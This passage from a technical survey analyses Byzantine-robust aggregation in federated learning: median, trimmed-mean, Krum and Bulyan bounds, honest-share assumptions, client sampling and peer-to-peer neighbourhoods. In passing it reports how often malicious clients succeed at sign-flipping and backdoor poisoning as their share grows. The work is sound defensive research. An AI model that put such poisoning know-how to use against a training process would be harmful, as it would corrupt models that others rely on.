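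| Malicious fraction δ | Lower bound, any rule | Upper bound, both medians | Upper bound, trimmed mean | Upper bound, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 5.1 | 0.84 | 6.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 121 | 149 | 33 |

The last two columns also come from formulas by Allouah and colleagues. These formulas assume that the server is given f, trims exactly f values from each end, and runs a slightly modified Krum. For the medians, the guaranteed maximum error is 2.7 standard deviations of the honest clients' values when 20 percent of clients are malicious, 6 at 40 percent and 11 at 45 percent.

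The gap between the bounds is wide. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) improves the known bounds for Krum and provides the first ones for Multi-Krum, but leaves tight values for the two medians and the trimmed mean as an open problem. For the coordinate-wise median, a textbook inequality already narrows the gap a good deal. Suppose the median of one parameter lies above the honest mean. At least n/2 of the values are at or above the median, and at least n/2 − f of those are honest, which is a share a = (½ − δ)/(1 − δ) of the honest group. By Cantelli's inequality, if a share a of a group lies at least T above the group's mean, then T² is at most (1 − a)/a times the variance. Substituting for a gives

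κ ≤ 1/(1 − 2δ) = 1 + 2δ/(1 − 2δ).

For the five rows of the table this is 1.25, 1.67, 2.5, 5 and 10, so the figure of 121 overstates the coordinate-wise median's worst case about twelvefold. κ still grows steeply, doubling between 40 and 45 percent.

### One attacker is enough to cost a median something

The 1 in that last formula does not shrink when attackers are few. Suppose 50 honest clients send −1, another 50 send +1, and a single malicious client sends +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The median of the 101 values is +1, so the squared error equals the variance and κ is at least 1, while the lower bound for any rule is 1/99.

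Allouah and colleagues use this construction to prove that κ is at least 1/3 for both medians and for Krum, at every n, whenever there is at least one attacker. A median depends on which side has more clients but not on how many more, so one client can move it all the way from one group of honest values to the other. The trimmed mean stays close to the ordinary mean when f is small, and its κ is roughly proportional to f. In this example, dropping one value from each end leaves 49 values of −1 and 50 of +1, which average about 0.01.

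### Heterogeneity multiplies the damage

Because κ multiplies the honest variance, the same attackers do more harm when honest clients' data differ more. Allouah and colleagues carry this through to training. Let G² be an upper limit, throughout training, on the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. If each honest client computes its gradient on all its data, then after T steps the server has found a model at which the honest gradient satisfies

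‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + (a term proportional to 1/T).

More training removes the second term but not the first. If all honest clients hold the same data, G is zero and the gradient still shrinks to zero even when 45 percent of clients are malicious. Otherwise an error floor remains, and doubling G quadruples it. The 1/(1 − 2δ) bound for the coordinate-wise median grows by the same factor when the malicious share rises from 10 to 40 percent. A better rule can lower the floor but not eliminate it, because every algorithm has a worst-case error at least proportional to (f/n)G².

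Random noise from sampling the data is less of a problem than heterogeneity. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) analyse clients that send running averages of noisy gradients. In their bound, the noise terms shrink as training continues, but heterogeneity leaves an error term of 4κζ that does not, where ζ limits the typical difference between an honest client's gradient and the average. Averaging over time cancels noise because noise changes from round to round, but it does not cancel heterogeneity, since a client such as a hospital with unusual patients sends unusual updates in every round.

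Allouah and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and a very uneven mix of digits across clients. They ran five attacks against each rule and recorded the model's best accuracy over 800 steps. Without attackers, the model reached 98 percent. Under the most damaging attack for each rule, it reached 57.9 percent with the geometric median, 27.5 with the trimmed mean, 19.5 with the coordinate-wise median and 10.2 with Krum, which is about the same as guessing. Four of 17 is far below one half, so both medians were well within their breakdown points. The trimmed mean did worse than the geometric median even though its upper bound is smaller at this malicious fraction.

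One remedy is to reduce the variance before aggregating. In nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues propose, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, itself included, and then applies the robust rule. The new coefficient is at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

When 1 percent of clients are malicious, mixing cuts the medians' upper bound from 4.1 to 0.41. With four attackers among 17 clients, it raises the bound from 8.3 to 23. Mixing nevertheless raised the lowest accuracy in the experiment to 75 percent for both medians, 79 percent for the trimmed mean and 70 percent for Krum. Worst-case bounds are evidently a poor guide to how much a change will help against the attacks that researchers run.

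### What the number of parameters changes

The κ of the coordinate-wise median does not depend on d, the number of parameters, because the definition compares squared distances. Bolatov and colleagues use a linear definition, in which the error itself is at most κ times the average distance of the honest updates from their centroid. Their κ is 2(1 + f/(n − 2f)) for the geometric median and √d times that for the coordinate-wise median. For the image model with 1,663,370 parameters, √d is about 1,290.

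The √d factor in the coordinate-wise median's bound is an artifact of the proof. Bolatov and colleagues trace it to a conversion between two measures of a vector's length, the sum of its absolute entries and its straight-line length. A slightly different argument avoids the conversion. For each parameter, the median's error is at most 2(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average absolute deviation of the honest values. These average deviations form a vector that is the average of one vector per honest client, and the length of an average never exceeds the average of the lengths. The coordinate-wise median therefore has the same linear coefficient as the geometric median, with no √d. Allouah and colleagues had already removed a similar dependence on dimension from an older bound.

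Dimension affects whether the coordinate-wise median must lie in the convex hull of the updates, the set of all their weighted averages. The three honest updates from earlier, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), have the origin as their coordinate-wise median. Their convex hull is a triangle in which every point's entries add up to 1, so the origin is outside it.

The robustness coefficient barely reflects this failure. The squared error is 1/3 and the variance is 2/3, so their ratio is only 0.5. With 1,000 clients that each push a different parameter, the ratio falls to 1/999, yet the median still discards the entire honest step. The ratio is small only because the error equals the honest step, which is itself small relative to the spread.

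Validity conditions address this by specifying where the output must lie. Convex validity requires the output to be in the convex hull of the honest updates. A rule can guarantee this only if t < n/(d + 1), where t is the largest number of malicious clients the server allows for. For the image model, tolerating one malicious client would require more than 1.6 million clients.

Box validity is a weaker condition, which requires the output to be inside the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the honest updates. In the example, this box is a cube with the origin at one corner. The coordinate-wise median satisfies box validity whenever t < n/2, because each of its entries lies between two honest values.

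Filtering before taking the median can weaken this guarantee. In *Coordinate-Wise Median in Byzantine Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues study a rule that picks the n − t updates lying closest together and takes their coordinate-wise median. They prove box validity for this rule only when t < n/3, because all t attackers may be among the n − t chosen updates and must still be a minority there.

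### Distance from the honest centroid

Box validity does not guarantee that the output is close to the honest centroid, because the box can be large. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between them relative to the server's uncertainty about where the honest centroid is. If exactly t clients are malicious, the honest centroid is the average of one group of n − t updates, but the server cannot tell which group. The paper therefore uses the smallest ball that contains the averages of all such groups. The approximation ratio is the distance from the output to the honest centroid, divided by the radius of this ball.

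For rules that satisfy box validity, with t < n/3, the abstract says the worst-case ratio is at least min{(n − t)/t, √d}. The proof establishes a smaller lower bound, √(½ × min{⌊(n − t)/t⌋, d}). With many parameters and 20 percent of clients malicious, the two formulas give 4 and 1.41. The abstract's formula seems to be missing a square root. With many parameters and one malicious client out of ten, it gives a lower bound of 9, but the paper also proves that the ratio for an existing box-valid algorithm never exceeds 2√n, or about 6.3.

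The bound does not rise with t, but the ball grows when the server has to allow for more malicious clients. The construction in the proof shows this with ten clients. The t malicious clients send all zeros. The honest clients form groups of t, and each group sends a 1 for its own parameter and 0 for all others. Any clients left over send zeros. Only t clients send a 1 for any given parameter, and the server cannot rule out that they are all malicious, so a box-valid rule must return zero for every parameter.

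| t | Distance from output to honest centroid | Radius of the ball | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 2.0 |

The error nearly doubles from one attacker to three, but the radius almost triples.

A rule with a low ratio can still be unsafe, because malicious updates also stretch the ball. The centre of the ball always has a ratio of at most 1, the best possible guarantee. In the running example with two attackers at −9, the averages of eight updates range from −1.54 to 1.0, so the centre is −0.27, a step in the wrong direction. If the attackers send −9 million, the centre moves to about −1.1 million and its ratio is still 1, while the median stays at 0.95. Cambus and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that good approximation alone did not give good training results when malicious clients sent outliers.

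### Distance from the honest updates

In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) ask whether a rule's output always lies within c × r of the centre of the smallest ball containing the honest updates, where r is the ball's radius. Attackers cannot enlarge this ball because it depends only on the honest updates. The honest centroid is inside the ball, so an output that meets the condition is within (c + 1) × r of the centroid.

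They prove that the geometric median meets this condition with

c = 2(n − t)/(n − 2t),

which is 2.67 at 20 percent malicious and 6 at 40 percent. These figures are the square roots of the medians' upper bounds on κ, because the same distance argument produces both.

The true worst case may be much milder than the formula allows. In the paper's counterexample, with about a third of the clients malicious, the geometric median is 1.08 radii from the centre, compared with the formula's limit of about 4. For a single parameter, the median never leaves the honest range, so c = 1 for any malicious minority, yet κ still goes to infinity as the malicious share approaches one half. This is because κ compares the error with the typical honest deviation, while r depends on the most extreme honest updates. A rule's output can therefore be many standard deviations from the honest centroid and still be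 no further out than some honest client.

With more than one parameter, the geometric median can also fall outside the convex hull of the honest updates. Suppose t + 1 honest clients send (0, 0), t honest clients send (1, 0) and t attackers send (0, 1). That hull is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but for large t the geometric median is close to (0.21, 0.21).

Other rules have smaller factors but need more computation than the geometric median, which takes only a few passes of Weiszfeld's algorithm. Minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − t updates with the smallest maximum distance between any two, achieves c = 1 + 2t/(n − t). This is 1.5 when 20 percent of clients are malicious and 2.33 when 40 percent are. The best possible rule keeps c below √2 for any malicious minority, but it computes a ball for every group of n − t updates. With 100 clients and t = 20, there are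 about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups.

For the coordinate-wise median, box validity alone guarantees only c = √d, because a corner of the box can be √d times r from the ball's centre. The bound on κ gives a much smaller c when d is large. When 40 percent of clients are malicious, κ = 36 keeps the output within six honest standard deviations of the honest centroid. One standard deviation is at most r, and the centroid is within r of the ball's centre, so c is at most 7 for any number of parameters.

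## Why a defence may assume 80 percent honest clients

Both medians withstand any malicious minority, but a defence built on one of them may still assume that 80 percent of clients are honest. The figure may be a condition in a proof, below which the guarantee no longer holds. It may be a safety margin that keeps the malicious share far enough below one half to limit the error to what the designer will accept. It may also be only the honest share used in the experiments.

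In a basic median-centroid defence with a fixed cut-off, assuming that 80 percent of clients are honest is a design choice, unless an extra step reduces the number of honest clients available.

### Shares taken from experiments

In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) compared six aggregation rules on 20 clients, of which four, eight or up to nine were malicious. They describe 20 percent as a small but significant share of attackers and 45 percent as close to a majority. Their theorem requires only that malicious clients make up less than half. The mildest test had 80 percent honest clients, but no result depends on that share.

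Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, used ten clients, one or two of which reversed the sign of their gradients. Their proof holds for any share of attackers below one third, which would allow three of the ten. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, four of the 17 clients were attackers, so 76 percent were honest. An attacker share of one fifth is convenient in small simulations because a fifth of 10 or 20 clients is a whole number.

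### What a safety margin gains

A better reason for a margin, from the same experiments, is that accuracy falls well before the breakdown point. Karakulev and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, while malicious clients sent enlarged updates with the sign reversed. With 20 percent of clients malicious, the coordinate-wise median reached 85 percent accuracy and the geometric median reached 86 percent. With 40 percent malicious, accuracy was about 64 percent for the coordinate-wise median and 76 percent for the geometric median. Against the geometric median, a backdoor in a model that classifies pictures of clothing succeeded about 10 percent of the time when 20 percent of clients were malicious, and 95 percent of the time when 40 percent were.

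The margin also has to grow as clients' data become more varied. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, ran six attacks on a digit classifier with 20 clients. They distributed half the data at random and half in order of label, so clients held different mixtures of digits. Under the most damaging attack, the coordinate-wise median reached 88 percent accuracy with five attackers, 87 percent with six and 58 percent with seven. With six attackers, raising the sorted share from 50 to 60 percent cut accuracy from 87 to 53 percent, and raising it to 70 percent cut accuracy to 9 percent, about the same as guessing.

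So 70 percent honest clients were enough for one data set-up but not for another. A required honest share means little without a limit on how much the honest clients differ. The coordinate-wise median's bound on κ gives a rough idea of how much a larger honest majority helps. The bound triples as the malicious share rises from 20 to 40 percent, and at 49 percent it is ten times its value at 40 percent.

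### Proofs that need more than a bare majority

Some defences do need extra honest clients, usually because they process the updates before taking a median or because some updates never arrive.

Krum compares whole updates, so an attacker can match the honest centroid in every parameter but one and deviate only in that one. With a million parameters, the distance from a typical honest update to the centroid is about 1,000 times the spread of a single parameter. A malicious update can therefore be off by that much in one parameter and still look ordinary. Bulyan addresses this by taking the n − 2f candidates that Krum chooses and trimming the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter.

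Bulyan needs more than a simple honest majority because of how it selects candidates. The server leaves out 2f of the n updates, and in the worst case all of these are honest, while all f malicious updates are among the n − 2f candidates. Honest updates are then a majority of the candidates only if n > 4f. Bulyan's published condition is slightly stricter, n ≥ 4f + 3, which leaves at least three values to average after trimming. For large n, this requires just over 75 percent of clients to be honest. The added 3 matters more for small n. With 15 clients, Bulyan tolerates at most three attackers, so 80 percent of clients must be honest.

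**Bucketing** is the batch-means rule of Chen, Su and Xu with randomly shuffled batches and any robust rule in place of the geometric median. It aims to make honest inputs more alike, and averaging random pairs roughly halves their variance. But an attacker corrupts its whole batch's average. Wang and colleagues explain that the breakdown point of a median therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if every attacker lands in a different pair.

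With 20 clients, bucketing in pairs produces ten averages. Four attackers can corrupt at most four of them, but five attackers land in five different pairs with probability 0.52 and then corrupt half. Over hundreds of rounds this is bound to happen many times, so the limit is again exactly 80 percent honest clients. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, rules with bucketing failed beyond four attackers, while the same rules without it tolerated at least six.

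Bucketing may also perform poorly when the share of attackers is within its limit. With four attackers among 17 clients, Allouah and colleagues found that it raised the coordinate-wise median's lowest accuracy from 19 to 43 percent but cut the geometric median's from 58 to 40 percent. They argue that random grouping reduces the variance on average but greatly weakens worst-case robustness.

For asynchronous agreement, a proof gives a threshold of exactly 80 percent honest clients. In this setting there is no server, and the clients exchange values until they hold nearly the same one. Because messages can take arbitrarily long, a client cannot distinguish a slow honest client from a silent malicious one. It must therefore go ahead once it has n − f values, where n is the number of clients and f is the maximum number that may be malicious. In a simple algorithm, it then drops the f smallest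 and f largest values and averages the remaining n − 3f.

Two honest clients may have lists that differ in 2f places, because each may have missed f honest values that the other received, and the f attackers may have sent the two clients different numbers. Their averages are sure to move closer only if the trimmed lists still overlap, which requires n − 3f > 2f, or n > 5f.

Five clients, including one attacker, are not quite enough to guarantee that the honest clients converge. Suppose the honest clients hold 0, 0, 1 and 1. A client holding 0 may receive 0, 0 and 1 from honest clients (counting its own value) and 0 from the attacker. After trimming, it averages 0 and 0 and stays at 0. A client holding 1 may receive 0, 1 and 1 from honest clients and 1 from the attacker, and so stay at 1. The attacker can repeat this every round, so the gap between the honest clients' values never closes.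 With one more honest client, each list keeps three values after trimming, and the gap shrinks by at least a third every round.

This threshold does not apply to an ordinary federated server, which receives the updates itself and does not need to reach agreement with other machines. Serverless learning does not always require it either. When messages arrive on time, the algorithm by Cambus and colleagues needs only n > 3f, and more complex asynchronous protocols also need only n > 3f because their clients report whose values they have received.

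**Nearest-neighbour mixing.** After mixing, an honest client's average can include up to f malicious updates, so the bound on the new coefficient, 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), grows with the attackers' share. It is lower than the original κ only if

δ < κ/(8 + 9κ).

This threshold is below 1/9 for any κ. With the upper bound on κ for the medians, it is about 9.4 percent, so mixing improves their guarantee only when at least roughly 91 percent of clients are honest. The combined rule remains robust for any f < n/2, even when mixing does not improve the guarantee. Wang and colleagues found that mixing gave high accuracy even when nine of 20 clients were malicious, provided that half of the data was spread at random. With six attackers, the rules failed once more than 80 percent of the data was sorted by label.

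| Method | Condition | Honest share needed | Most attackers, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median alone | n > 2f | above 50% | 9 |
| Median after bucketing in pairs | n > 4f | above 75% | 4 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | above 75% | 4 |
| Simple asynchronous agreement | n > 5f | above 80% | 3 |
| Mixing, to lower the medians' bound | δ < 0.094 | above 90.6% | 1 |

The bucketing condition in the table is for an even number of clients.

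Other thresholds come from the limits of a proof, and a better proof may remove them. *Byzantine Machine Learning* proves that Multi-Krum's κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when it averages n − f updates and n > 3f. According to the paper, the condition n > 3f comes from the construction in the proof. Multi-Krum is robust whenever n > 2f.

Another example is centred clipping, whose original guarantee held only up to 10 percent malicious clients. Wang and colleagues give a bound on κ that is finite for any malicious minority, but it grows from 1 at 10 percent malicious clients to 4 at 20 percent and 79 at 40 percent. The bound also assumes a clipping radius based on the honest centroid and variance, neither of which the server knows. In their experiments, an equivalent rule fell to about 10 percent accuracy with five attackers among 20 clients, even though the new bound covers that share of attackers.

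### The price of preparing for 49 percent

If a rule can tolerate 49 percent malicious clients, it might seem wasteful to plan for only 20. The trouble is that protection has a price even when nobody attacks. Let f̂ be the number of attackers that a rule is built to withstand, and f the true number, with f ≤ f̂. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that every such rule has

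κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

The argument extends the one for the matched case, f̂ = f, and again has each client send either 0 or 1. If any f̂ clients send 1 and the rest send 0, the rule must disregard those f̂ clients, even if all of them are honest.

| Rule built for | No attackers | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% malicious | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 40% malicious | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
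| 49% malicious | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.58 |

With no attackers, a defence that prepares for 49 percent attackers has a smallest possible worst-case error, measured by κ, almost four times as large as one that prepares for 20 percent. Better engineering cannot remove this increase, because it follows from requiring the rule to withstand f̂ attackers. The same factor, multiplied by the heterogeneity G², is a lower bound on the worst-case training error. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) had already shown that, without attackers, the worst-case error grows with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate.

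A plain median has no setting for f̂, so its κ is always high. With 100 clients and no attackers, the coordinate-wise median's κ is 49/51, or 0.96, the same as in the bottom row of the table. Assuming that 80 percent of clients are honest lowers κ only if the defence uses that assumption, for example by averaging the 80 percent of updates closest to the median.

Suppose ten honest clients send six zeros and four ones, so the honest centroid is 0.4 and the median is 0. Averaging the six updates closest to the median also gives 0, while averaging the closest eight gives 0.25. The larger group's average is closer to the honest centroid, but the group must include a malicious update if three or more of the ten clients are attackers.

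Preparing for strong attacks can make a defence worse against weak ones. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) finds robust rules "too conservative" against clients that only train on wrong labels. A likely reason is that these clients still send updates of ordinary size, which the mean dilutes, while a robust rule also suppresses honest clients with unusual data.

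### Guessing too low and guessing too high

Chen, Zhang and Huang measured both kinds of error on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The server used a trimmed mean that dropped the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values. Either none or four of the clients were malicious, and malicious clients sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent for the most and least even of the three ways they divided the data.

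| f̂ | Honest share assumed | No attackers, uneven data | No attackers, even data | Four attackers, uneven data | Four attackers, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 81% | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 75% | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 56% | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

The row for f̂ = 3 is close to an 80 percent assumption. When the true honest share was 75 percent, guessing one attacker too few lowered accuracy by 43 points on uneven data and 50 on even data. Guessing three too many lowered it by 11 points on uneven data and 2 on even data. The failure is so abrupt partly because the noise was large enough that one noise vector left in the average ruins it. Attackers who stay close to the honest updates would probably do less damage when the server underestimates their number.

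Whether protection is worthwhile depends largely on how much the clients' data differ. On even data, preparing for four attackers lowers accuracy by 2.3 points if there are none and raises it by 66 points if there are four. If these are the only two possibilities, protection raises expected accuracy if the chance of an attack exceeds about 3 percent. On uneven data, the loss is 17 points and the gain is 45, so the chance would have to exceed 28 percent. A network of well-vetted hospitals with very different patients could reasonably decide against strong protection, at least if accuracy were its only concern.

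Published advice differs accordingly. Wang and colleagues suggest setting f̂ to the largest number of dishonest clients the rule can withstand, such as five out of 11, and accepting a larger error. Chen, Zhang and Huang recommend overestimating as little as possible but never underestimating. When clients have similar data, the first policy looks better because it adds little error and removes the risk of a collapse. When their data differ greatly, it can add more error than the attack is likely to, and an assumption such as 80 percent honest becomes attractive if there is independent evidence for it, for instance from how clients join.

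### Inferring the number of attackers

A server could avoid the guess by estimating the number of attackers from the updates. Karakulev and colleagues give each client a probability of being honest and repeat three steps:

1. Average the updates, weighting each by its client's probability.
2. Compute the weighted variance of the distances from that average.
3. Recalculate each probability from how plausible the client's distance would be under a normal distribution with that variance.

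The server estimates the malicious fraction as one minus the average probability that a client is honest. It starts afresh each round, so the number of attackers can vary between rounds. The published pseudocode starts every probability at 1, but the update formula then leaves them all at 1, so a working version has to start them lower.

On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method reached 88 percent accuracy with 40 percent of clients reversing their updates. Multi-Krum did equally well, but it was given the number of updates to keep. Without attackers, the Bayesian method matched the plain mean, so preparing for attackers did not seem to reduce accuracy. This does not contradict the lower bound, which concerns the worst case, because the data in these tests were only moderately uneven. Chen, Zhang and Huang saw large losses only on a much more uneven split, which Karakulev and colleagues did not try.

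The method still needs an honest majority. Its robustness theorem gives κ = 4(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ), where δ is the share of malicious clients. κ is 5.3 when that share is 20 percent, 12 at 40 percent and infinite at one half. The theorem applies to an exact search for the most tightly clustered group of n − f updates, but the server runs an approximation that may settle on a solution that is only locally best.

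Estimating how many clients are malicious does not identify them. When six of the ten clients in the running example send −9, the data fit "four malicious clients" very well, so this method would discard the four honest clients, as the median filter did.

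## Which clients the honest fraction counts

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and two of them are malicious, so 80 percent of the hospitals are honest. If only six hospitals are online in a round and both attackers are among them, 67 percent of that round's participants are honest. If the attackers hold 60 percent of the patient records and the server weights updates by records, the honest share of the weight is 40 percent. If one attacker instead registers ten extra fake accounts, 8 of the 20 accounts are honest, or 40 percent.

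Conditions such as f < n/2 apply to the updates the server combines in one round, as weighted by the server. A high share of honest clients in the whole population helps only to the extent that it carries over to those weighted updates.

### The population and the active set

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes two forms of federated learning in commercial use. In the cross-silo form, up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all take part in every round. In the cross-device form, the server picks a small fraction of thousands to billions of phones or similar devices each round. The clients whose updates it combines in a given round are the active set, and the malicious share of this set varies by chance.

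If 20 percent of a large population is malicious and the server picks 10 clients at random, the probability of exactly j attackers is

(10 choose j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ʲ.

Summing this probability from j = 6 to j = 10 gives 0.64 percent, the chance that attackers form a strict majority in a round. The chance of at least one such round in 1,000 is 1 − (1 − 0.0064)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.8 percent. The median fails when at least five of the ten clients are malicious, which happens in 3.3 percent of rounds. Krum tolerates up to three attackers among ten clients, and 12 percent of rounds have more.

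| Clients per round | More than 20% malicious | At least half malicious | Strict malicious majority | At least one such majority in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 3.3% | 0.64% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 37% | 0.26% | 0.056% | 43% |
| 30 | 39% | 0.023% | 0.0052% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 42% | 0.0002% | 0.00005% | 0.05% |

When 80 percent of the population is honest, larger samples soon make a malicious majority very unlikely. They do not help a rule that needs 80 percent honest clients in every round, because the honest share of a sample averages exactly 80 percent and falls below that by chance nearly half the time. With 50 clients per round, the population would have to be about 90 percent honest for such a rule to meet its condition in 99 percent of rounds. Bulyan tolerates 11 attackers among 50 clients, and if 20 percent of the population were attackers, a sample would contain more than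 11 in 29 percent of rounds.

These figures assume a very large population. In a small one, each attacker that the server picks leaves fewer to pick, so samples with unusually many attackers are rarer. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the chance that attackers form a strict majority in a sample of ten is 0.39 percent, compared with 0.64 percent in a very large population.

### When clients come and go

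The server does not always control the size of the active set, because phones lose their connection and satellites pass out of view. In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) analyse a system in which each client joins each round independently with probability p. They look for rounds in which the Byzantine share of the active set reaches the aggregation rule's limit, although the Byzantine share of the whole population is below it.

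When a round samples k clients from a population with malicious fraction q, the variance of the malicious share in that round is about q(1 − q)/k. At q = 0.2, the standard deviation is 6 percentage points with 50 clients, 13 with ten and 20 with four. The malicious share therefore varies more in smaller rounds, but the chance that attackers form a strict majority does not rise steadily as rounds shrink. At the same q, they do so in 10 percent of three-client rounds, 4 percent of two-client rounds and 20 percent of one-client rounds.

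Maric and Abbas stress that a round over the limit need not do harm, since the effect depends on what the attackers send and how similar the honest updates are. They also note that the formula for many rounds treats the rounds as independent. In satellite networks, the same clients tend to come into view together, so bad rounds may cluster.

A more serious problem arises when attackers choose when to take part. If malicious clients participate with probability p_B and honest ones with probability p_H, the malicious share of the active set is on average about

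q·p_B / (q·p_B + (1 − q)·p_H).

If 20 percent of clients are malicious and they participate four times as often as honest clients, they make up half of the active set. They can also skip busy rounds and join together in rounds with few participants, where each attacker has more influence.

Maric and Abbas recommend that the server set a minimum size for the active set, and skip the round or wait for more updates if too few arrive. They also suggest trimming more heavily in small rounds and capping the weight of clients that participate unusually often. The cap would limit attackers who are always available, but it would presumably also penalise honest clients that are often available, such as phones that spend most of the day charging.

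### Counting the absent clients

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, restore the population's honest share by including absent clients in every aggregation. In their method, DeMoA, clients send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, and the server stores the latest momentum vector of every client. Each round has four steps:

1. The server samples each client with probability p and sends it the current model.
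2. Each sampled client multiplies its old momentum by 1 − αp, adds α times its new gradient and sends the result. The constant α sets how much the new gradient counts.
3. The server multiplies the stored momentum of every absent client by the same factor, 1 − αp.
4. The server applies a robust rule, such as the median, to all n vectors, fresh and stored.

If 20 percent of all clients are malicious, 20 percent of the vectors in step 4 are malicious, even when most of the sampled clients are attackers. Each client has one vector however often it takes part, so frequent participation does not give an attacker extra votes. The stored vectors of absent clients are out of date, but if the model changes slowly, they remain close to what those clients would send now.

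Using the same factor for every client reduces noise. The server could instead leave absent clients' vectors unchanged and have only the sampled clients shrink theirs, by 1 − α. The result would be the same on average, but the shrinking would then depend on which clients were sampled, which would add variance proportional to the squared length of the stored vector.

In the main test, 25 clients, five of them malicious, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Each client took part in a round with probability p = 0.1, an average of 2.5 clients per round, and by the binomial formula attackers outnumbered honest clients in about 7 percent of rounds. Two standard methods that used centred clipping to aggregate only the sampled clients collapsed after such a round in their first pass through the data. DeMoA stayed stable and had the best final accuracy in most settings. It did poorly with some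 other robust rules, which Otsuka and colleagues attribute to low participation combined with too many attackers for those rules.

The theory covers much smaller malicious shares than the experiments test. In the paper's simplified example, with a typical robust rule and no noise in the gradients, δ must be below 1/(600(1 − p)), which is 0.19 percent when a tenth of the clients take part. The paper calls this condition mild because the limit does not fall to zero as participation does, but the limit is about a hundredth of the 20 percent used in the test.

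Storage is another obstacle. For the image model with 1,663,370 parameters, one vector takes about 6.7 megabytes at four bytes per number, so storing one for each of a million clients would take about 6.7 terabytes. That is feasible for a model this small, but probably not for a large one with many millions of users.

In *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, Malinovskii (2026) has the server clip gradient differences (the changes in a client's gradient from one model to the next), so even a round full of attackers can shift its estimate only a limited distance. Otsuka and colleagues object that this approach needs large batches of data or full gradients, which take a lot of computation in deep learning. In their tests, a version adapted to momentum mostly avoided collapse but was less accurate than DeMoA.

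### Neighbourhoods in peer-to-peer training

Without a server, each participant combines updates itself and has its own active set. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) studies a system in which each node requests models from s random peers in every round and combines them with its own. Requesting models is safer than having nodes push them, because pushing would let attackers send theirs to every honest node in every round.

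El Mrini and colleagues define the effective adversarial fraction as b̂/(s + 1), where s is the number of peers each node draws per round and b̂ is the largest number of malicious peers that any honest node draws in any round, up to a small probability of error. With 100 nodes, 10 of them malicious, and s = 15, a node draws 1.5 attackers on average. But 90 honest nodes make 18,000 draws over 200 rounds, and some of those draws include far more attackers than average. The paper sets b̂ = 7, so the effective fraction is 7/16, or 44 percent, although 90 percent of the nodes are honest.

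An eighth attacker would make half of the neighbourhood malicious. The chance of that is about 1 in 700,000 for a single draw and 2.6 percent over all 18,000 draws. With more than 10 malicious nodes, the effective malicious fraction reportedly passes one half and robust aggregation fails. An 80 percent honest population would therefore be far from enough for this network.

| Nodes | Malicious | Peers drawn | Malicious share of network | Effective fraction |
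|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 10% | 44% |
| 30 | 6 | 15 | 20% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 3 | 6 | 15% | 43% |

The 30-node network has a larger malicious share than the 100-node one but a smaller effective fraction, because a neighbourhood of 16 can contain at most the network's six attackers. In the 20-node network, some honest node almost certainly has all three attackers in its neighbourhood at some point. The network still reached close to 75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as when every node communicated with every other.

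The number of peers each node needs to keep an honest majority grows slowly with the size of the network. In a simulation of 100,000 nodes with 10 percent malicious, 30 peers per node gave every honest node an honest majority in all 200 rounds. The binomial formula gives about a 6 percent chance that at least one node would meet a malicious majority in such a simulation.

### When one hospital holds most of the data

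A median, like a mean, can weight clients by how much data they hold. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' values and adds up their weights, starting from the lowest value, until the sum reaches half of the total weight. The value at that point is the weighted median. If one client has more than half of the total weight, the weighted median is that client's value, whatever the others send.

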